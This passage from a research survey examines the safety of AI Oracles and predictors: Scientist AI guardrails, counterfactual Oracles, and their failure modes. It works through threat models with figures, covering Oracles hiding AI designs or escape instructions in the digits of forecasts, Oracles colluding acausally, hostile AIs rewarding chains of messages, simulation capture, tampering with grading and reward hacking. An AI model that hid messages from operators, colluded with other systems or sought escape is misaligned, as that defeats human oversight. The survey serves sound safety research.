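A manipulative agent might also appear inside one of the system's theories. Wei Dai raised a similar possibility for BoMAI, that simulated beings might predict accurately until people relied on them and then change their predictions. Bengio and colleagues reply that operators could discover such a theory by asking the system to explain the data, and that a theory containing a malicious agent would predict the harm that agent causes, so the guardrail would become more cautious. This works if the theory describes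 the agent as part of the world, but it is less convincing for Wei Dai's case, where the beings themselves decide what the theory predicts.

### Whether good prediction needs a goal

To answer a hard question, a system may have to plan which theories to examine, what to calculate and where to look for more information. If it learned to pursue accuracy as a goal, it might have an incentive to acquire more computers or make its readers easier to predict.

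Bengio and colleagues would leave such decisions to the scaffold, whose code people can inspect. The system could search a database or run a program to improve its answer to the current question, but training would never reward it for any other effects of these actions. The training data are fixed, so gaining influence over the world would not improve its score.

This removes the reward for having such a goal, but training could still produce a network that has one by accident. Bengio and colleagues address this possibility with an argument about probability. They call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit, and they prove that

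P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short because it assumes most of what it needs to reach its conclusion. Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Sampling random networks would not reveal R for accurate predictors, because almost none of those networks would predict well. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards that pattern.

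They illustrate the first point with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The number is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But errors in a trained network can have a common cause. If a single flaw, such as rating every friendly message as harmless, produced all 10,000 errors, the share might be closer to one in 100. The paper acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors followed patterns that many predictors share.

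The argument also applies only to harms that require many errors or very large ones, whereas in the escape model behind the counterfactual Oracle, a single answer can lead to the Oracle's release. A bare probability leaves little room for persuasion, but Scientist AI could also show the operator the statements behind its estimate, which leaves more. The guardrail is supposed to block an explanation that would persuade operators to disable their monitoring, but it relies on the same kind of Predictor, which might fail to detect the danger.

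### No tests so far

The case for Scientist AI is theoretical so far. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and LawZero describes it as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, with experiments proposed to test them. One proposed experiment would train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those that fit the objective about equally well. Finding many would show that R is not small, though the design could still be unsafe if the search found none.

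In the experimental paper on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence had been affected. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. One disturbance, dropout, is also a training technique, so the researchers discuss whether a model might be able to detect that it is in training. The experiment did not use a Scientist AI or test whether a predictor trained on contextualised data avoids manipulation.

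### Turning the predictor into an agent

A user could build an agent around a predictor that has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how the user could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do next to achieve the user's goal, carry out the answer and report what happened. That goal could be to persuade an operator to release another AI.

The paper proposes using another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks each question and answer and blocks any that are too risky. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks, since a weaker one might not understand a dangerous plan. It would also need protection from users who wanted to remove it. The paper says technical measures alone cannot solve this problem and also calls for laws and international treaties.

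Guardrails also have a mathematical limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program that labels every possible agent safe or unsafe will mislabel at least one. The proof constructs an agent that runs the labelling program on itself, then does something dangerous if the label is "safe" and something harmless if it is "unsafe".

This matters less for a guardrail that can err on the side of caution. If it wrongly labels the contrary agent unsafe, it only blocks a harmless action. The proof therefore doesn't show that a guardrail must let a dangerous agent through, but it suggests that operators should avoid giving an agent a copy of the guardrail that checks it.

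The 2026 safety theorem does not cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor, although LawZero says such agents are a focus of its current research. The theorem applies to a single Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee would hold if several Predictors interacted.

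## Oracles that cooperate with one another or with a later AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke proved their safety result for a single counterfactual Oracle, assuming nothing in its answer can affect the outcome after an erasure. Other Oracles can break that assumption, and so can an AI that appears before the grader settles the reward. Forum users worked through several such cases in 2019. Some of these cases require agents that reason in unusual ways about agents like themselves, but others need only an accurate forecaster.

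### A hostile AI that appears before the reward

In the contest, cousin_it won a prize for an objection that Armstrong then analysed. It starts with a single Oracle, which is asked to forecast a share price two days ahead. After one day, a hostile AI takes over the world, including the stock market and the grader. If there was an erasure, the Oracle is still waiting for its reward, and the hostile AI can decide the reward. It might give the highest reward only if the hidden answer contains instructions that would have led people to build a hostile AI sooner.

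If there is an erasure, nobody reads these instructions, so they change nothing. But the Oracle has to write its answer before the draw, and otherwise people read the instructions and may follow them.

The hostile AI could reward the Oracle by opening the grader, reading the stored answer and raising the score. The answer would then affect the reward even after an erasure, so the proof would no longer apply. The AI could instead leave the grader alone and push the share price to a number whose digits encode the instructions. The proof still holds, but when the Oracle honestly reports the price it expects if nobody sees its forecast, that number is the dangerous message. The Oracle would have to be almost certain of the price, because averaging over several possible prices would scramble the digits.

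### How the chain runs backwards

The effect can spread to earlier Oracles if their forecasts overlap. Suppose a hostile AI would appear on 10 June even if every Oracle answered honestly. Each day a new Oracle answers a question, and its reward arrives two days later. Suppose also that a successful message produces a hostile AI within a day.

| Oracle | Date of answer | Date of reward | Hostile AI that could control the reward | Hostile AI that the Oracle's message could produce |
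|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 June | 11 June | 10 June | 9 June |
| B | 8 June | 10 June | 9 June | 8 June |
| A | 7 June | 9 June | 8 June | 7 June |

Oracle C predicts that a hostile AI will control its reward on 11 June, so it writes the message. Oracle B forecasts a world in which nobody reads B's answer, but people in that world probably read C's. B therefore predicts a hostile AI on 9 June, a day before its reward, and has the same incentive to write a message. The same argument applies to A and to every earlier Oracle whose forecast overlaps with the next one's. cousin_it pointed out that a message could travel back from decades ahead in this way.

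Each new AI in the chain must gain enough power to affect the earlier Oracle's reward before that reward arrives. An Oracle whose reward arrives in two days gains nothing from a message that leads to a takeover a year later. The chain must also end in a hostile AI that would have appeared anyway, so it can make a takeover happen sooner but can't produce one on its own. If both friendly and hostile AIs might appear, and only the hostile ones use the chain, the chain could also change which kind appears first.

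Relying on Oracles makes this problem worse. A counterfactual Oracle forecasts a world in which the Oracles are silent, and if people need Oracles' answers to build a safe AI, a hostile AI is more likely in that world. cousin_it concluded that nobody should use Oracles that give long answers. Wei Dai thought this was too categorical because such Oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances.

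### What the hostile AI must be willing to do

The Oracle needs only ordinary causal reasoning to do its part. It predicts which agent will control its reward and writes whatever that agent will reward.

The hostile AI needs a less usual reason to reward the Oracle. By the time it can do so, the erasure has already happened and nobody in its world will ever read the message, so the reward takes some effort and gains it nothing there. The only benefit is that a similar AI comes to power earlier in the world without an erasure.

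Wei Dai compared this to a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, you receive $10,000, but only if the predictor expected you to pay on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying just loses you $100, but before the toss, someone who would pay can expect to gain $4,950 on average. A hostile AI would take part in the chain only if it were the kind of agent that would pay in this experiment. Armstrong noted that an AI that considered only the future of its own world would have no motive to take part, but people are unlikely to have much control over how a hostile AI reasons.

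### Two Oracles that reward each other

Counterfactual Oracles could also bring about a hostile AI that would not otherwise exist. Armstrong described two such Oracles, each with its own erasure draw. Each one's answer contains a hidden design for an AI that would give the other Oracle the highest reward. An Oracle is rewarded only when its own answer is erased, but people will probably still read the other's answer then and may build the AI it describes.

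This is a case of acausal cooperation, in which agents that do not communicate each act on the expectation that similar agents will make the same choice. *Acausal Trade*, a forum reference entry, defines such trade as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it.

To see when this pays, take the case where Oracle 1's own answer has been through an erasure. People read Oracle 2's answer with probability 1 − ε. The design in it works in time with probability p, and the resulting AI raises Oracle 1's reward by an amount G. Hiding a design in its own answer costs Oracle 1 some accuracy, which lowers its expected score by L. If both Oracles make the same choice, hiding designs pays when

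(1 − ε) × p × G > L.

The chance of Oracle 1's own erasure multiplies both sides equally, so it drops out.

Armstrong gave no figures, so the values here are only illustrative. Let ε = 0.01, p = 0.001 and G = 0.1. The left side is then 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000099. Under squared error, moving a forecast by 0.001 from its best value adds 0.001², or 0.000001, to the expected penalty. The gain is 99 times the added penalty, so hiding the designs would be worthwhile at any chance of success above about one in 99,000.

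There must also be enough altered digits to encode a design. If a forecast has six decimal places and the Oracle can change only the last three, the forecast can carry one of 1,000 messages, or about ten bits. A program of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would need about 2,400 spare digits. Rounding every forecast to three decimal places would remove the hidden message, and the operators would lose almost nothing.

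An oracle could make room for the design by spreading it over many forecasts, but it would lose more accuracy. A thousand forecasts with three spare digits each could hold the program. If each forecast moved by 0.001, the total loss would be 0.001, about ten times the expected gain, unless the AI raised the score on many of the forecasts. An answer in prose has far more room for a hidden design.

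### Whether a causal Oracle would refuse

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects and ignores that similar agents may choose alike. Whether this theory protects the Oracles depends on whom the AI rewards. The table shows the change in Oracle 1's expected score in the example, in millionths, relative to both Oracles being honest.

| Oracle 1 | Oracle 2 | If the AI rewards Oracle 1 regardless | If the AI rewards only an Oracle that hid a design |
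|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Hides a design | Honest | −1 | −1 |
| Honest | Hides a design | +99 | 0 |
| Hides a design | Hides a design | +98 | +98 |

If the AI rewards Oracle 1 regardless, honesty leaves it better off by one millionth whatever Oracle 2 does, so a causal Oracle answers honestly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, though both would gain if both cooperated.

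An AI that could read the stored answers might reward only Oracles that had taken part. Armstrong studied this case formally. With these figures, Oracle 1 then does better by hiding a design if it thinks the chance that Oracle 2 has hidden one is more than about 1 per cent. Armstrong counted a group of causal counterfactual Oracles as safe, but in this example they are safe only if each is almost certain that the others are honest.

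He did recognise that another Oracle could lead one that reasons causally to cooperate. Suppose Oracle 2 follows functional decision theory, so it chooses as if it were setting the output of its program everywhere the program runs, including inside other agents' predictions. It commits to hiding a design. If Oracle 1 can read Oracle 2's code, it sees the commitment and works out, by ordinary cause and effect, that it will earn more by hiding a design too. Operators might control how their own Oracle reasons, but they can't assume they control how an Oracle in another laboratory reasons.

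Building only one Oracle may not help either if it is unsure whether others exist. One forum user pointed out that the Oracle could design an AI to search for other Oracles and reward those that would have done the same. Another worried that this might happen early in the development of Oracles, because a system that knows little about the world can't rule out having partners. The Oracle's answer might not need to describe an AI if it could persuade people to reward every Oracle that gave the same answer.

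An Oracle could also coordinate its answers with its earlier and later ones. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that this can cancel the benefit of making an Oracle myopic. Each answer might be slightly worse for its own question but shaped to make the other questions easier. If the Oracle expects all its answers to follow this pattern, each could earn more reward overall, even though each aims only at the reward for its own question.

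Current language models do not reason about such choices consistently. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told models how similar another player's reasoning was to their own and asked them to choose between cooperating and defecting. At 80 per cent similarity, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 defected in one response because defecting had a higher payoff whatever the other player did. In another, it cooperated after calculating an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. It could defect even at 100 per cent similarity. These responses come from a simple game whose rules the models knew, so they are weak evidence of whether an Oracle would look for partners by itself. But they suggest that designers cannot assume an Oracle will reason in either way.

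### Self-confirming forecasts without a deal

Using several counterfactual Oracles can bring back self-confirming forecasts even if the Oracles don't cooperate. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own Oracle about semiconductor prices. Each Oracle assumes that people will read the other's forecast but not its own. Each therefore adjusts its forecast to the other's, and the only forecasts that neither would change are self-confirming.

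The 26 companies show how large the effect can be. One counterfactual Oracle forecasts a profit of 6 for company 20, and the self-confirming forecast is 10.5. With two Oracles and separate erasure rates of 1 per cent, each forecast o has to satisfy

o = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o),

which gives about 10.4. The second Oracle has removed nearly all the protection that the erasures gave. Both Oracles are accurate about the world they forecast, and neither needs an unusual decision theory.

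A forum user described a more dangerous version, in which one Oracle forecasts share prices, the other forecasts crop yields, and both forecasts encode the same hostile AI. In the world that the crop Oracle predicts, people read the share-price forecast and release the AI, which then controls farming so that the yields encode its own program. This makes the crop forecast correct, and the share-price forecast is correct for the same reason. Making both Oracles myopic and causal would not prevent this, because each is only predicting what would happen without its own answer. But ordinary forecasts could also be consistent with each other, and the example does not show that the Oracles would arrive at the dangerous pair.

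### When someone else controls the reward

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) challenged Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that both their designs were safe and useful. He listed problems that the counterfactual Oracle leaves unsolved, two of which concern outsiders who might take over its reward.

The outsider might be a hostile AI or an unfriendly government, and the reasoning it needs depends on whether it already exists when the Oracle answers. A hostile AI that appears only after an erasure has to give something up for a benefit in another world. A government that exists before the draw can adopt a policy of seizing the grader after an erasure and rewarding favourable answers. It can expect to gain from this policy by ordinary cause and effect, because people usually read what the Oracle writes. Once an erasure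 has happened, the government gains nothing by carrying out the policy, but the Oracle only has to believe that it will.

Dai also worried that the Oracle might come to believe it was probably in a simulation. The beings running the simulation could change its reward at a chosen moment, so the Oracle would give the answer they favoured. An Oracle on the real Earth, unable to tell the difference, would give the same answer, which might help those beings take over. This scenario requires only ordinary uncertainty from the Oracle about where it is, but it also requires beings willing to spend resources on influencing a world they may have no physical way to reach. Dai had raised a similar concern about BoMAI.

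In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues described a related problem they called "anthropic capture", in which a hostile future superintelligence could run many simulations of a predictor to influence its predictions. They warned that asking a predictor to assume an unlikely event makes this worse, because a simulator could easily arrange such an event, such as a lucky result from a random number generator.

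An erasure is exactly such an event. Suppose the Oracle starts with a probability s that it is in a simulation, and that every simulation includes an erasure. After assuming an erasure, its probability of being in a simulation becomes

s / (s + (1 − s) × ε).

If s is 0.1 per cent and ε is 1 per cent, this is about 9 per cent. If ε is instead one in a million, it is 99.9 per cent. Rarer erasures leave people with more answers, but also give the Oracle more reason to suspect that any erasure is part of a simulation.

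A reader asked Armstrong how an Oracle could know that it was the one in a particular box when a distant superintelligence might be simulating that box. One suggestion was to give simulated worlds a starting probability of zero. The reader replied that designers would have to build this in before training, because if they added it to the question instead, a simulation could include the same instruction and then reward the Oracle for ignoring it.

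### Keeping the forecasts apart

Armstrong's main remedy for the chain is to widen the erasure, so that a draw that hides one Oracle's answer also hides the answers of all other Oracles until the reward arrives. The Oracles then forecast a world in which nobody reads any of their answers, which also removes the self-confirming forecasts. A single draw has to cover all the Oracles, just as it has to cover all the questions when one Oracle is asked several.

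A shared draw requires every laboratory to take part and everyone to agree on what counts as an Oracle. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that ordinary trading programs also make predictions that affect prices, and that people do the same without machines when they inflate an asset bubble. Even a draw that covered every Oracle might not prevent deals if the Oracles were unsure that it did. It also would not stop a hostile AI that appeared by itself from rewarding a single Oracle.

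Shorter forecasts leave less time for a takeover. If an Oracle forecasts only a few minutes ahead, a hostile AI would have to appear and gain control of the reward within those minutes. Armstrong suggested that operators could allow longer answers when the forecast is shorter. But short forecasts rule out most of the questions that make an Oracle worth having, such as the size of next year's harvest or the result of a medical trial.

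Operators could also agree on a date that no forecast may cross. If all answers to questions asked in May are graded by the end of May, a chain in June cannot extend back into May. One such gap protects all the Oracles before it, provided that no hostile AI appears by itself in that period. cousin_it objected that this needs worldwide coordination and protects only the past. People in May would depend on people in June keeping the agreement, and Oracle users would always be tempted by longer forecasts.

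A pause after each erasure is less restrictive. Whenever an Oracle that forecasts N days ahead has an erasure, everyone stops using Oracles for N days, so no later Oracle can pass a message back to it. When there is no erasure, people can use Oracles as often as they like. Customers could cover their losses with the "erasure insurance" suggested in the contest.

The time lost to pauses depends on the length of the forecast. With one question a day and an erasure rate of 1 per cent, erasures come about 100 working days apart. Two-day forecasts would stop work for about 2 per cent of the time, but forecasts a year ahead would stop it for about 78 per cent. The pause also comes too late to affect another Oracle that has already answered, and it can't stop a hostile AI that arises during the pause from rewarding the Oracle directly.

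Armstrong also proposed guarding the Oracles with a system that shuts them down without reward if a takeover seems imminent. The hostile AI would have to defeat another machine's shutdown system, which might be harder than disabling its own. He combined this with a reward that counts early forecasts much more than later ones. If the weight halves every month in a year-long episode, an AI that takes over after six months controls only about 1.5 per cent of the total weight. A shutdown would also cancel the remaining reward.

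The threat of shutdown should discourage cooperation among Oracles that see their choices as linked, since agreeing to help one another raises the risk for all of them. The threat has less effect on a causal Oracle, because after an erasure its own message cannot make a takeover more likely, so its risk of shutdown is the same whatever it writes. It is still less likely to sacrifice accuracy, because the hostile AI has little reward left to offer.

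### Oracles that refuse deals

Armstrong also proposed a three-step procedure for choosing answers that would make an Oracle reject every deal of this kind.

1. It supposes that its own program gives a fixed default answer, such as a blank, everywhere the program runs.
2. It works out what the other Oracles would do in that case.
3. It treats their answers as fixed and picks its own best answer by ordinary cause and effect.

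In the earlier example, Oracle 2 gains nothing by hiding a design if Oracle 1 will only give a blank. Oracle 1 therefore expects Oracle 2 to answer honestly, and its best response is to be honest too. Armstrong thought a group of counterfactual Oracles would be safe if all but one of them reasoned like this.

The method fails if Oracle 2 would hide a design whatever Oracle 1 did, because step 3 then favours hiding one as well. Oracle 2 therefore has a reason to pretend that its choice is fixed. An earlier program might also have built Oracle 2 to behave this way, and Oracle 1 would have to detect that. The Oracle also has to know which Oracle it is. If it thinks it could be either one, it may choose the policy that would be best for both and cooperate after all.

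Refusing deals can make an Oracle's forecasts less accurate, since the other Oracles may respond to its real answer rather than to the blank one it imagined. Armstrong added that such an Oracle would have a reason to design a successor that reasoned differently, so its designers would have to make sure that any successor kept the method.

Step 1 has a more basic difficulty, which is that the Oracle has to suppose that its program gives an output it may not actually give. Functional decision theory relies on the same kind of supposition, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticised its proponents for not explaining how to calculate what would follow. He suggested that an agent could instead suppose that it was the kind of agent that makes a particular choice, which is at least possible. Nobody has shown that this would give an Oracle the protection that Armstrong wanted.

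### Assuming that every similar program is silent

A forum user proposed that each Oracle simulate the world, find every program with the same logical structure as its own, and delete that program's output from the simulation. The user compared this to a simulated world where every calculation of the millionth digit of pi gives 7, so even the maths books there print 7. For company 20, both Oracles would forecast 6, because each would assume the other was silent.

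Deciding which programs are similar enough is difficult. If the share-price Oracle and the crop Oracle have different designs, they might not recognise each other. The user who proposed the method suspected that one Oracle of each type would still be dangerous.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that counterfactual Oracles can avoid self-confirming forecasts only if they assume a world where Oracles do not and cannot exist. Nobody knows how to train an Oracle to assume this. Erasing an Oracle's answer gives a real example of a world without that answer, but no episode takes place in a world where Oracles are impossible. Such a world may also differ too much from ours to be useful. A commenter suggested assuming instead that Oracles exist but nobody can read their answers, so that people would have no reason to build another.

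Another option is to assume that a simple predictor with fixed outputs has replaced the Oracle. If that predictor always gives 6 for company 20, the Oracle forecasts 7.8 and has no further forecasts to react to. Someone still has to choose the fixed outputs, and an Oracle that could influence that choice would regain some control over the result.

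## Whether training gives an Oracle the intended aim

Nobody knows how to train an Oracle to assume that all similar programs are silent, and it may be hard even to train one whose aim is limited to the current question. Most of the safety arguments so far describe an Oracle that pursues exactly the reward its designers wrote down. But developers can only adjust a neural network's parameters until its answers score well, and several different aims might produce the same answers. Researchers call the problem of producing the intended aim "inner alignment".

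### The counterfactual Oracle as supervised learning

In a 2019 post, Dai translated the counterfactual Oracle into supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer. A loss function measures how far the network's answer is from the label, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. For a share price forecast, the label is the price three months later.

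An erasure, in Armstrong's terms, is the random selection of an episode for training. When an episode is selected, the answer stays hidden until the label is known, though people may look at the question. The Oracle never stops learning, because the world changes and old examples become a poor guide.

Dai listed several problems that this version leaves open. The network might behave badly while it is still adjusting to a change in the world. An approximate answer might also be dangerous. If the Oracle cannot predict a committee's decision exactly, it might predict the decision of a similar committee whose values are not quite human. This would affect the many contest entries that relied on predicting people. The last problem on the list was inner alignment.

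### Why the draw comes after the answer

Paul Christiano makes the case for random selection in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on Arbital. Developers normally collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. The system may meet new conditions after deployment, or it may have learned patterns that held only in the training examples. For example, an Oracle trained on records up to 2025 could detect that a question concerns 2026 and treat it differently.

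Christiano's remedy is to let any question become a training example and to decide which ones do only after the system has answered. Let x stand for everything the Oracle can observe before answering, and S for the selection of that episode. The draw ignores x, so P(S | x) equals the erasure probability ε for every x. Bayes' rule then gives

P(x | S) = P(S | x) · P(x) / P(S) = ε · P(x) / ε = P(x).

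On average, selected episodes look exactly like the others, so the Oracle cannot tell them apart. Christiano concluded that a learner that behaves well in training must also behave well in use. He thought the precaution was stricter than most systems would need.

The guarantee means that dangerous behaviour is equally frequent in selected and unselected episodes, but it does not make that behaviour rare. If an Oracle would write an escape message in one episode in 10,000, the operators would probably read such a message before training could correct the network, because erasures are rare.

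"Behaves well" also means only that the answers earn a low loss. If the grader overlooks a kind of harm in the answers, it will overlook it in every selected episode. Random selection stops an Oracle from behaving well in training and badly at other times, but the developers still need the grade to measure what they care about.

### Different aims with the same score

In the comments on Dai's post, Alex Turner raised the familiar worry that the Oracle might tamper with the machine that computes the loss. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network, would not optimise for such tampering, so the danger was an inner alignment problem.

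Dai then distinguished an Oracle that wants its answer to be close to the label from one that wants the machine to record a low loss. Only the second has a reason to tamper with the machine. But Dai soon noticed that the first could also be dangerous, because it could change the label to match its answer. A safe Oracle would have to treat the label as fixed even if it found a way to change it. Dai called such an Oracle "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

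The table shows what an Oracle with each aim would do. All four aims lead to the same forecast as long as the Oracle sees no way to influence anything except the accuracy of its current answer.

| The Oracle's aim | What it would do if it found a way out of the box |
|---|---|
| Match the label, treating the label as fixed | Give its best forecast and ignore the way out |
| Obtain a low recorded loss | Interfere with the grading |
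| Bring the answer and the label together by any means | Make the outcome fit its forecast |
| Obtain a low loss over many episodes | Gain control over later questions or their grading, even if its current answer suffers |

Shutting the Oracle down after each question does not train it to care only about that question. In *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, a 2019 forum discussion, one participant asked how a shutdown rule could have this effect. If every episode starts afresh, the network never experiences a shutdown it could learn from. The participant also pointed out that a nearly identical version of the Oracle will soon face a similar question. An Oracle that wanted this successor to do well would still have a reason to escape.

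Even an aim limited to the current episode might have strange consequences. Forum user Ofer imagined an Oracle that arranges for many copies of itself to run in conditions where each is sure to get a perfect score. It would do this because it expected to be one of the copies, not because it cared about them. Christiano replied that training would penalise this behaviour if it appeared in a training episode, so he considered it another inner alignment problem.

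### Whether gradient descent favours short-sighted Oracles

Ofer also argued that a training method that evaluates one episode at a time could still produce a far-sighted Oracle. In his example, the developers leave the network unchanged if it succeeds in an episode and replace all its parameters with random ones if it fails. A network lasts a long time under this rule only if it keeps succeeding, which it may do partly by making later episodes easier.

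Suppose an honest network succeeds in 90 per cent of episodes. Its chance of surviving 100 episodes is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Another network spends its first ten episodes influencing which questions people will ask. It succeeds in only 80 per cent of those episodes, but in 99.9 per cent of later ones, so its chance of surviving 100 episodes is about 10 per cent. The rule therefore favours the manipulative network, even though nobody added up scores across episodes.

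Dai replied that gradient descent works differently. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss in the current episode, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Suppose an Oracle shifts its forecast by an amount a from the best value because this makes the next question easier. Let the loss in episode t be

Lₜ = aₜ² + 1 − aₜ₋₁,

where aₜ² is the cost of the current shift and aₜ₋₁ is the benefit from the previous one. If the shift stays the same, the loss per episode is lowest at a = 0.5. But gradient descent treats the previous answer as fixed, so the gradient is 2a and the update is

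a ← a − η · 2a,

where η is the size of the step. If η is 0.1, each update reduces the shift by 20 per cent, and after 20 updates only about 1 per cent of it is left.

Ofer accepted that his argument did not apply to gradient descent, though he thought it still applied to evolutionary methods. Hubinger distinguished two ways developers could end up with a far-sighted Oracle. They may use a training method that rewards performance across episodes, or they may use one that does not but still get a far-sighted network because such networks are simpler or easier to find.

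Dai doubted the second possibility because he expected a network to have parameters that control how far ahead it looks, which gradient descent could gradually reduce. Hubinger was less confident. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor often sets how much later rewards within an episode count, but the episode boundary is just where the developers stop counting rewards. If an agent's actions in one episode can affect the next, he thought it would be natural for the agent to continue valuing rewards beyond the boundary. Dai answered that an Oracle trained by supervised learning need not have steps or a discount factor.

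Christiano said that most common training methods were known to converge, at least roughly, to maximising reward within each episode. He knew of no mechanical test for this, but suggested asking whether a given method would be more likely to produce a system that sacrifices current reward for future reward.

These arguments give some reason to expect training to remove far-sighted behaviour that reduces accuracy, but less reason to expect it to remove far-sighted aims. In the calculation above, the gradient is zero when a is zero. An Oracle that would exploit a way out but has not yet seen one gives its best forecast in every training episode, so gradient descent has nothing to correct. An Oracle that understood its training might also avoid shifting its forecasts until it could escape.

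Christiano's remark about common methods also dates from 2019, and some researchers now deliberately train language models to learn across episodes, as in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026). Developers would therefore need to check which kind of training an Oracle had received.

### Testing for hidden incentives

Experiments from the same period show that a change of method can easily produce far-sighted behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built tiny environments where a learner could improve its future scores by changing the data it would later receive. A learner passed if it did not take advantage of this.

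In one test, the learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers, both with an average of 0. Predicting 0 for each gave the lowest immediate error. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly 0 in the next round. Doing this raised the expected squared error in the current round by at least 0.25 but allowed a smaller error in the next.

In the other test, the learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the current round's score by half a point and raised the next round's by one point. A learner that always cooperated averaged 0 points per round, and one that always defected averaged −0.5. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current round, so the learner was supposed to defect.

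Ordinary gradient-based learners passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, even when selection was based on only one round. A learner that cooperated in that round had probably also cooperated in the previous one, and was now benefiting from it.

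Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, also failed the second test in three of five runs, without any selection between learners. In those runs, it cooperated in about 80 to 90 per cent of rounds. Cooperation had mostly followed cooperation and defection had mostly followed defection, so the learner overestimated the value of cooperating in the current round. Short-sighted settings therefore do not always produce short-sighted behaviour. However, this learner did not have access to its previous move, and one that did might have avoided the mistake.

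Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner gave up immediate reward, the next learner in that copy got the later benefit. This brought most failures close to the level of ordinary training, though one setting still produced up to 20 per cent cooperation. Swapping did not work well in a larger simulation of a news service, where population-based training made recommendations more accurate but also changed the users and their interests more.

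A company could create the same incentive by training 20 Oracles and repeatedly copying those with the best records. Even if gradient descent removed an Oracle's reason to influence later questions, this selection could restore it. The rules for training Scientist AI forbid this kind of selection.

### A short-sighted Oracle can still manipulate

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* separates three properties that are easy to confuse. Whether an Oracle is counterfactual depends on which world its forecasts describe. A myopic Oracle ignores its other forecasts when choosing the current one. A "consequence-blind" Oracle ignores every connection between its choice of forecast and the state of the world.

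In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, a myopic Oracle that takes its influence into account would still announce that a run is certain. A counterfactual Oracle would have no incentive to do this, but if it also cared about later questions, it might distort its forecast to influence the real people who usually read it, much as someone asked about a fight between two fictional characters may choose the answer that impresses their friends. A consequence-blind Oracle would not choose its forecast for its influence in either of these ways.

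A non-myopic Oracle's behaviour would also depend on how it added up its scores. Suppose each forecast earns 0.9 points for accuracy or, equivalently, a penalty of 0.1 for inaccuracy. An Oracle that maximised total points would have a reason to keep people asking questions, because it would earn 90 points from 100 forecasts but only 9 from ten. An Oracle that minimised total penalties would have a reason to stop them, because its penalty would be 10 for 100 forecasts but only 1 for ten. Both would fit the training data equally well.

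The training data may also not determine whether an Oracle maximises its expected score or reports what it believes. If forecasts of 80 and 30 per cent would both be self-confirming, an Oracle maximising its score would pick 80 per cent, because that outcome is more predictable. An Oracle that only reported its beliefs would have no preference between the two. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggests that training might favour reporting beliefs, because maximising the score takes an extra calculation that makes no difference when the forecast cannot affect the outcome.

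It is also unclear whether the Oracle wants its forecast to look good at the time it answers or after the outcome is known. If it wants the forecast to look good afterward, it might use a later opportunity to make an old forecast come true. Historical records can't show which aim it has, because they contain no such opportunities.

One reader thought Oracles would obviously be myopic by default. One of the post's authors thought this was more likely than not, but said that no gradient pushes training towards myopia and that nobody could yet guarantee it or test for it. Complete blindness to consequences, the most desirable property, seemed unlikely to arise by default.

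Even a predictor that has no model of itself can produce self-confirming forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes one that writes a story about the future and revises it until it seems plausible. If the predictor treats another system as always right, it will reject any story in which that system makes a mistake. It may then adjust the system's forecast and people's response to that forecast until the two agree. Its author later accepted that this would not always happen, but the example shows that hiding an Oracle's existence from it would not be enough to prevent such forecasts if its stories could still include another very accurate predictor.

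### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a way of training language models to be short-sighted without making them useless at longer tasks. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA judges it only by

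rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where rᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action actually led to. A causal diagram shows that a system trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's estimate.

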